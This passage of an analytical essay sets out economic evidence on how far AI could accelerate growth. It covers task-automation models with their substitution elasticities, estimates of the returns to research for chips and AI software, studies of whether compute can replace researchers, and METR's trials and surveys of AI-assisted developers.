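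The formula assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do no other work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, analyses a laboratory that can move its budget from the tasks AI does to the tasks it doesn't. His equations imply that if AI does half the tasks at no cost, research goes (1/2)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as it would with people alone. That is 2.4 times with σ at 0.2, 4 times at 0.5 and 32 times at 0.8. These figures are twice those in the table because the laboratory can put twice as many people on each remaining task. A whole economy would gain as much only if displaced workers could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the economy's gain would probably be between the table's figures and these.

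### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol used live music to explain why some services keep getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in Mozart's day. But musicians could work elsewhere, so their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying services whose productivity rises slowly, those services take a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it moves towards the rate of the slow sectors as their share grows.

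Whether this happens depends on σ. Suppose people spend equal amounts on two goods, and one becomes ten times cheaper relative to the other. If σ is 0.5, the cheaper good's share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent, because people buy more of it but not enough to make up for the lower price. If σ is 2, its share rises to 91 percent.

Farming and computing have both followed the first pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP in American agriculture has grown 3.3 percent a year since 1950, compared with 1.2 percent in private business as a whole, yet farming now makes up only about 1 percent of GDP. Computer chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income going to the owners of computers has fallen to 3.0 percent, after rising from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. The earlier rise shows that new uses can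 outweigh falling prices for a time.

### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

If machines make up a smaller share of the economy as they improve, growth should have slowed long ago. Jones and Tonetti explain that firms kept growth from slowing by moving more tasks from people to machines. They had a ChatGPT research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

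When people concentrate on fewer tasks, they do more of each one, which raises the limit their work sets on output. If machines take over a fraction x of human tasks each year, the limit rises by about x/(1−σ) a year. With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 percent. Labour productivity in Jones and Tonetti's accounts grew by 2.3 percent a year, so automation explains all of that growth, and people hardly improved at any given task. Jones and Tonetti calculate that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87 percent of later TFP growth, even with the machines already in use still improving.

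This calculation takes σ as given, so it doesn't provide independent evidence that σ is low. It also relies heavily on ChatGPT's ratings, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and people's improvement could explain nearly all of the growth. A historian's count of automated tasks in even one or two sectors would be a useful check.

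### Their simulations to 2060

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply, which raises output and pays for more research. Research gets harder at a rate of β = 3, population grows by 1 percent a year, and people get 0.5 percent better at each task per year. Jones and Tonetti set how much tasks differ in difficulty to match the record of automation since 1950. That record can't show what happens to the last few tasks, so they run the model with all tasks eventually automated, with 3 percent never automated, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

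If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person is about 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above in 2060. These numbers are provisional. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft gave gains of 4 and 19 percent, and Jones's slides for a talk in May show 4 and 15 percent, apparently for the same dates. In all versions, AI adds at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth up to 2040, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The three assumptions about the last tasks give practically the same path for 75 years, so the choice among them hardly affects a forecast for 2050.

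The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Growth then exceeds 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The May slides show growth of 13 percent, and Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives that as the figure for 2040. This path starts from growth of 4.2 percent, far above the recent American rate, so the economy has not followed it.

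Both simulations use a σ of 0.3. Between them they cover most of the range of forecasts for 2050, and the difference comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti express this in a ratio, approximately:

(people's yearly improvement + x/(1−σ)) / current growth of output

Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above 1. The historical rate of automation gives (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about 1, and the computer industry's rate of 4 percent gives about 2. The first figure is more exactly 0.95, and at that ratio growth would settle at 19 percent a year, though only in the distant future. At 0.8 it would settle at 4 percent. The historical evidence is far too rough to distinguish a ratio of 0.95 from one of 0.8.

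### When automation outruns the bottleneck

The ceiling formula applies to a fixed set of automated tasks, but the ceiling rises each time AI takes over another task. Davidson and colleagues think growth can explode despite bottlenecks. For that to happen, the number of tasks left to people must fall faster than scarcity raises the cost of each one, so that human work makes up a falling share of total costs. If that continues, machines do almost everything that matters for output, and building more machines raises output nearly in proportion.

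The arithmetic that Jones and Tonetti apply to the past also gives the pace this requires. Suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of the work they have taken over, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks without loss, and the number of workers and their skills stay constant. The table shows what fraction of the remaining human tasks AI would have to take over each year for the ceiling to rise at a given rate.

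| σ | Growth of 2.5% a year | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 7.3% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 5% |

Varying σ between 0.2 and 0.5, where most estimates lie, changes the required pace of automation by less than a factor of two, while going from ordinary to explosive growth changes it about tenfold. So for anyone who expects automation to continue, its speed matters more than σ. But 30 percent growth would require very fast automation. If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, as ChatGPT's ratings imply, and AI took over 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year for 24 years, people would be left with about 0.2 percent of tasks. The automated tasks would have to include physical work, and AI could not simply take over the easy ones first.

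Charles Jones doubts that the last tasks will be automated quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In his slides, he cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. With Tonetti, he lists jobs that people may keep for decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

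Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs growth requires. In this view, σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input, and energy or something similar becomes the limit. The blogger points out that the tasks AI can complete in tests by the research organisation METR have rapidly become longer, and cites some demonstrations of dexterous robots. But METR's tests mostly involve software, and the claim that the trend extends to physical work is the blogger's own. A robot that can learn to fold a shirt may still be too slow, fragile or expensive to replace an electrician.

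Bayesian Investor points out that robots could build power stations and more robots even if nobody can automate professional sport. Jones and Tonetti's model treats every task as essential to all output, including investment, so it overstates how much such tasks limit industrial growth. Measured GDP growth could still be modest. If the things people buy are poor substitutes for each other (a low σ), most spending would shift to care, teaching and entertainment by humans, and industry's share of GDP would shrink as farming's did.

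If the bottleneck view is right, the rate of automation should stay near 2 percent of remaining human tasks a year, or fall as the remaining tasks get harder. AI services should make up a shrinking share of spending as they get cheaper, while wages and prices rise in the work AI can't do. For the opposing view to be right, the rate of automation has to reach several times its historical level and stay there, in construction and care as well as offices, and human work has to make up a steadily falling share of costs. Complete automation of one or two industries would not be enough to support that view, since that has happened many times before.

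### Whether past estimates of σ apply to advanced AI

Economists rarely observe σ between tasks directly. They usually estimate how firms change their mix of capital and labour when wages or equipment prices change. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that favours 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms use more machines partly by automating more tasks, which raises measured substitution between capital and labour even if the tasks are poor substitutes. According to Bayesian Investor, Jones and Tonetti's model now uses a σ of 0.2.

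This reasoning supports a σ well below 1 for moderate changes in an economy where people do much of the work, but it is weaker for AI that can do nearly everything. The estimates come from price changes of perhaps tens of percent, and the ceiling formula extends them to inputs that become unlimited, assuming σ stays constant. The potential error from this assumption grows with automation. When half of costs remain in human tasks, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 1.3 to 2, but when 1 percent remains, it raises the ceiling from 7 to 100. If AI can do every task, σ between tasks no longer limits growth.

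Past data may also understate how far firms can redesign production when the incentive is large. For example, a shop can operate without cashiers even if no machine does everything a cashier did. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task but keep the list of tasks fixed. But AI could create new tasks that need people, such as checking its work, and with σ below 1 those would be additional bottlenecks.

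Coey also questions whether other parameters in Jones and Tonetti's model will hold. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, but companies have the strongest incentive to direct research at whichever tasks are scarce and expensive. AI could also make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, and it could make people better at the tasks they keep. People in the model improve by only 0.5 percent a year at each task, and every extra percentage point would raise the ceiling's growth rate by a percentage point. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a separate input. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in a task. Growth depends more on how soon machines become good enough at the remaining tasks.

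These objections are reasons to expect faster automation than in the past, but none is quantified. Even so, a σ estimated from an economy in which people still do many essential tasks is good evidence about the next ten years but poor evidence about an economy in which people do almost none of them. Research needs separate estimates, because the equivalent question there is how far computing power can replace researchers. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring, for each field, the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress.

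### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to accelerate. He reasoned that growth can explode only if computing and information readily replace other goods and inputs. If they do, spending should shift towards them as they get cheaper, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent, information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and productivity growth should speed up.

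Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and spending was not shifting towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but at the rates of the time they would have taken about a century to reach the levels that go with explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti's data update some of this evidence, and the results are still mixed. The falling income share of computers is another negative result. But capital's share of income in private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as it would if machines taking over more tasks raised that share faster than their falling cost lowered it. At that pace, it would take about 150 years to reach 100 percent. Greater market power could also have caused the rise, since profits usually count as income from capital.

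These tests can show that an acceleration has not begun, but they are poor at predicting when one might. Extending a trend in a straight line is most misleading for a self-reinforcing process, and the income shares will change only after firms have started using AI. The rate at which machines take over human tasks should change earlier, but the only current economy-wide series for it consists of a language model's estimates at ten-year intervals.

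## How fast research gets harder, and whether computing power can replace researchers

Economists estimate β, the rate at which research gets harder, by comparing past research effort in a field with the progress it produced. Growth models use these estimates. The estimates for computer chips and for the economy as a whole are very different, and the evidence on AI software is newer and weaker than the evidence for either.

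### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The values of 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant growth rate, so research productivity would not change.

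Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in most of the fields they studied. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily, while research on improving them generally grew much faster. In the American economy as a whole, the number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

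If there is no duplicated effort (λ = 1), β is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each one percent improvement in technology. In chips, research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent (all rates here are continuously compounded), so β is about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.65 percent, so β is about 3.1. Research productivity therefore fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, but much less for each doubling of the technology.

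The historical record determines the returns to research, r = λ/β, but not λ and β separately. If λ is 0.75, the same figures for the economy give a β of about 2.3, close to the 2.4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Either way, r is about 0.3.

The economy-wide estimate of 3.1 for β depends heavily on what counts as research. Research statistics miss much of the tinkering that happens in workshops and small firms. If that work made up a larger share of invention in the 1930s than it does now, total research effort has grown less than the statistics suggest, and the true β is lower. American productivity also benefits from ideas developed abroad, which American research spending doesn't include. If foreign research has grown faster than American research, the true β is higher.

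For chips, at least, different measures all give a small β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite earlier work by Davidson which found that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending over the long run, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson warn that both figures may be somewhat too high. Five halvings per doubling (r = 5) corresponds to a β of 0.2.

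That r describes what happens when all research inputs double, including laboratories and equipment, but AI would directly replace only the thinking. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that human thought makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, which reduces r from 5 to 3. It then doubles r because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it again because easy improvements are running out and many experts think current chip designs are near their limits. These last adjustments are judgements, but they leave r well above 1. If r for hardware is 3, the share of tasks that AI must automate to meet Davidson and colleagues' condition rises from 13 to 18 percent.

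### Why a return of 1 is the dividing line

To illustrate the threshold for AI that improves its own software, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two such researchers.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last: 2, then 6, then 18. The number of researchers only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing else changed. The doublings all take the same time when each needs exactly twice as much research as the one before, which corresponds to an r of 1.

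An r below 1 still allows fast progress for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as the total improvement in leading AI systems today, including gains from more and better chips. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last.

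Near the dividing line of r = 1, small errors in r change the forecast a great deal. By the same arithmetic, software would double about 9 times in the first year if r were 0.9, 12 times if it were 1 and 21 times if it were 1.1. No existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish these values.

The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion (6 to 16 powers of ten) after AI takes over AI research. Within that range, the limit could stop an acceleration early or hardly affect it.

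### Estimates for software

The table lists estimates of r for AI software and related fields, most of them from Epoch AI. The figures for language models and the second figure for image recognition come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Tadepalli lists the ranges for these figures. He calculated the range for chess engines from the standard error that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho report.

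| Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | – |
| Language models, research measured by papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | – |

The estimate for chess is the only one below 1, and its range includes 1. Chess engines and satisfiability solvers are also very different from the language models that would do the research. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range is above 1. But that range accounts only for statistical error, and deciding what to measure is a larger problem.

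Ho and Whitfill describe several ways of counting research inputs, all of them flawed. Counting published papers on language processing leaves out work in other fields that language models later used. Residual connections, for example, are a design feature of nearly all large models, but they came largely from computer vision research. Paper counts also omit the computing power used in experiments.

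Counting the staff and computing power of an AI company avoids that problem but leaves out academic research. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research costs. With that weight, research inputs double about 1.7 times a year. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year, and r is 1.6/1.7, or just under 1, about half their estimate based on papers.

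Counting researchers more broadly would raise r again. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year. If all of them contributed equally to the same threefold progress, r would be about 5. They probably don't, because many ideas that work in small academic experiments fail in the largest models. But the choice between counting one company and counting the whole sector changes r more than the statistical uncertainty in the estimate for language models does.

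The same difficulty affects the β of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software in their growth model. Tadepalli points out that they got their growth rate for software researchers, 110 percent a year, by fitting the model rather than measuring it directly.

Ho and Whitfill also see problems with measures of research output. They have only an average rate of software progress and must assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. They also doubt that the equation holds for AI. Economists developed it for an economy where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by thousands or more within a few years.

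Eth and Davidson raise the estimates because measures of efficiency miss some of the benefits of better software. They think gains in training efficiency, combined with better ways of using a model after training, could raise r by up to a factor of two. The entirely new abilities that software gives AI could plausibly double r again. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because all past progress came while computing power was growing rapidly, and that growth would stop if hardware were fixed. None of these adjustments is based on a measurement, and together they are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1. A later calculation by Davidson and Houlden, which Forethought cites, gives 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

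### How fast AI software improves

Any estimate of r for AI software needs a figure for how quickly the software improves. Researchers usually measure this by algorithmic efficiency, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares published estimates for language models. Their central values imply that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 to about 20 a year, and their uncertainty ranges extend from 1.5 to 400.

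The table shows what several estimates count. Its last two columns give rough calculations of r, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power described above. The first of these two columns assumes that research inputs keep growing as before. The second applies Ho and Whitfill's proposed correction for fixed hardware. If computing power for experiments contributes two-thirds of research effort, more AI researchers can raise only the other third, so r falls by a factor of three.

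| What the estimate counts | Improvement a year | r | r with fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in training methods that help equally at every scale, 2012–23 | 1.09 times | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Computing power for initial training (pretraining) to a fixed performance, 2012–23 | 3 times | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Price of a fixed score on science questions, open models, without hardware gains, 2024–25 | 3.2 times | 1.0 | 0.3 |
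| Training computing power for a fixed level on an index of many tests | 6 times | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including later refinement | 10 times | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Median across groups of similarly capable models | 16 times | 2.4 | 0.8 |

(The first and third rows use estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, as Tadepalli reports them.)

With fixed hardware and this correction, r stays below 1 in every row. Efficiency would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to bring r above 1. The correction assumes that the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers is exactly 1, and a different value could change the result completely.

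The higher estimates partly reflect a broader definition of software progress. The figure of 3 times a year covers pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The index and the comparison of similarly capable models also include some gains from refining models afterwards, though developers publish too little about this stage to measure it well. Epoch AI's figure of 10 times is meant to include all gains from both stages and has an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

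Estimates also depend on the method. One approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the requirement falls. Often only a handful of models qualify. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. Another approach is to fit a single equation to many models, which reduces the noise but requires stronger assumptions. The estimate of 3 times a year, for example, assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

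Prices can overstate software progress even more. The price of using a model with a fixed level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, according to Tadepalli. But this fall also reflects cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. After allowing for hardware, the open models in the table improved about 3.2-fold a year. Running costs are the better measure of how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support, while training costs measure how cheaply a developer can produce a model of a given ability.

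Even a correct estimate of past progress is hard to interpret, because many gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer designs. In very small training runs, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced, but it was 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolating to a large modern training run, they estimate that modern models have a more than 20,000-fold advantage. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data.

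If this is right, much of the measured progress happened because developers scaled up a few good ideas. Researchers with fixed hardware could not repeat that progress unless they found other improvements that work at their current scale. The result is uncertain because the extrapolation spans a factor of about 100,000, and gains may behave differently in larger models.

The second finding concerns better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. Developers now filter their training text carefully, pay for expert examples and use existing models to generate new material. Some of these gains took more computing power than the reported figures show. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the computing power, but that 3 percent leaves out the computing power used to train the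 larger model. But better data may depend less on scale than better designs do, and AI systems might be able to produce more good data without more chips.

These findings push r in opposite directions. Replacing the estimate of 3 times a year with 10 times doubles r, while removing the gains from larger training runs could cut it to a small fraction of its current value. Epoch AI's post concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but does not rule one out.

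### Whether researchers and computing power are substitutes

AI research needs people to think of ideas and chips to test them. If AI provided unlimited thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, the increase in research effort would depend on σ, which here measures how far better thinking can replace experiments. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research costs, unlimited thinking would multiply research effort by only 1.5 if σ is 0.5, and by 5 if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1, a millionfold increase in researchers would multiply effort by 100.

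Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this σ from AI companies. They assembled yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Their method relies on the fact that a company trying to keep costs down will use more of an input as it becomes relatively cheaper. If K is research computing power, H the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of computing power, the relation is:

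ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company raises its computing power per employee about threefold when σ is 0.5 and about 380-fold when σ is 2.58. The slope of this relation in the data is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu also allow for permanent differences between the companies.

This version gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their use of it so much that its share of research spending rose. By this measure, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

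The other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As models get larger, testing whether an idea works in the latest model takes more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a company's research computing power by the amount used to train its models, which gives the number of experiments the company could run near the frontier (the scale of the largest current models). This adds training computing power to the equation as another explanatory variable.

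That change reverses the answer. If a unit of computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models take 1,000 times as much of it to train, a frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. In the data, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as one would expect if experiments and researchers were complements. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more frontier experiments.

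| Data used | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The evidence for substitution is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. When they calculate computing prices differently, σ falls to 0.89, though the difference from 1 isn't statistically significant. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either. The estimates based on frontier experiments are all close to zero or negative.

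### Problems with the data and the method

The consistency of the frontier estimates offers limited reassurance because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments each company could run is therefore constant in their data. Once the equation includes training computing power, the only changes left in computing power per employee come from staff numbers. The second estimate of σ therefore reflects how staff numbers moved with wages and computing prices, not how companies chose between people and experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

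Other figures also involve guesswork. The staff counts include salespeople and administrators, which distorts the results unless researchers remained a constant share of employees. DeepMind's accounts provide reliable wage data for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's do for 2016 to 2018. For the remaining observations, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company used each year. When they simulate such errors, the standard errors roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42. Even these may be too small, because methods that allow for similarities among observations from the same company work poorly with only four companies.

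Better records would not separate cause from effect. Wages, computing power per employee and model size all rose together during the AI boom. If researchers became better at using large amounts of computing power, companies would pay them more and also give them more chips. The data would then look as if companies were substituting computing power for researchers, even if wages had no influence on the choice. Whitfill and Wu try to correct for this by using general wages for skilled workers in each company's location, which a single AI company is unlikely to affect. This hardly changes the result in the first version. But local wages don't explain why computing prices fell or model sizes grew, and they predict relative prices much less well in the second version.

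The method also assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price. Leading AI companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers and can train only so many new ones at a time. They get some of their computing power through deals with investors, on terms that may differ from the rental prices in the data. If a company buys more chips because it cannot hire quickly enough, the purchase is not evidence that chips are a good substitute for researchers.

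Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They say that the first has better data, but that adding training computing power should not have changed its estimate if the equation were correct. Tadepalli points out that the computing power in these data goes to training and experiments, whereas his model depends on how well AI systems running on chips can replace human researchers. An AI system could replace a researcher perfectly even if both still had to wait for experiments.

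### How large an experiment has to be

The two versions differ most over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Large numbers of AI researchers could also check experiments for errors beforehand, choose the most informative ones and stop them once the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions for a model or better tools around it, need little training.

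More efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on models of a fixed ability with the same chips. If they can learn enough from those experiments, computing power need not become a bottleneck, even if σ is low. But this does not help if each new idea needs a test at the frontier. Better algorithms improve what a company can do with its research chips and its training chips by the same proportion, so developers who use the gain to build more capable models can run only as many frontier experiments as before.

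Experience with large models somewhat supports the more pessimistic view. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Training the small models of 2019 to reason at length would probably have achieved little, however cleverly researchers had designed the experiments. Predicting how well a known method will scale is also easier than discovering which new methods will work only in large models.

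Among economic forecasts, the answer matters most to those that predict a sudden acceleration. In the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the sum must exceed 1 to produce a singularity. If fixed computing power cuts the software contribution to a third, that sum falls from 1.33 to about 0.67, and the singularity no longer occurs. But if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the same cut raises the share required for a singularity only from 13 to 15 percent, because hardware research contributes most of the sum. There is time before 2050 to design better chips and build more of them, so a forecast for that year depends less on whether researchers can do without additional computing power than on whether β for hardware stays near 0.2.

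## Experiments, company records and the spread of AI through firms

Projections of AI's effect on growth depend on how much time AI saves and how soon firms use it. The best evidence on time saved comes from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each change they make. Evidence on adoption comes mainly from business surveys.

### What a randomized trial measures

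In a randomized trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly choose which workers may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough tasks, those done with AI will be about as difficult on average as those done without it. If the average completion times differ by more than chance would produce, AI is the cause. The result applies to the workers and tasks in the trial and to the AI tools available at the time.

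A trial of this kind measures the labour saving on a task, one of the four inputs to Acemoglu's calculation, but not the effect on a firm's output. If a programmer finishes a task in six hours instead of ten, the researchers usually don't observe what she does with the other four hours, or whether a colleague spends longer checking her work. Suppose coding is 30 percent of the work of releasing a new version of a program, and the rest takes as long as before. A 40 percent saving on coding then reduces the total by only 12 percent. The effect on the economy also depends on whether customers want more software, how far prices fall and what programmers do if firms need fewer of them, and a trial with a few dozen participants is too small to change any of these.

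### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR (2026) has since tried to repeat the best-known trial. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or ruled out AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. The slowdown reflects how programmers used AI at the time, and they have since moved to AI agents that can carry out whole assignments.

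The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks AI's true benefit is probably larger than these figures, but considers the data only very weak evidence of its size.

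The main problem is that developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Randomization cannot correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. For example, if a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI cuts the time needed by 10 percent on half of them and by 60 percent on the other half, the average saving is 35 percent. If the developer withholds two-thirds of the tasks with the 60 percent saving, the measured saving will be 22.5 percent.

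Some of this selection was already present in the original trial. One participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, along with large open-ended projects (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*). The follow-up added a measurement problem, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

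Other designs have their own weaknesses. Giving everyone the same assignments would stop people from withholding tasks, but researchers would learn less about ordinary work. They could also randomize developers instead of tasks, but the people who gain most from AI would be even less willing to risk doing all their work without it. METR is considering both designs, as well as shorter experiments with higher pay.

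Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. For the value of their work, the median estimate was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The estimates probably differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have AI build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project.

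Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025, when experienced developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of people contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

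### A company that set out to double its output

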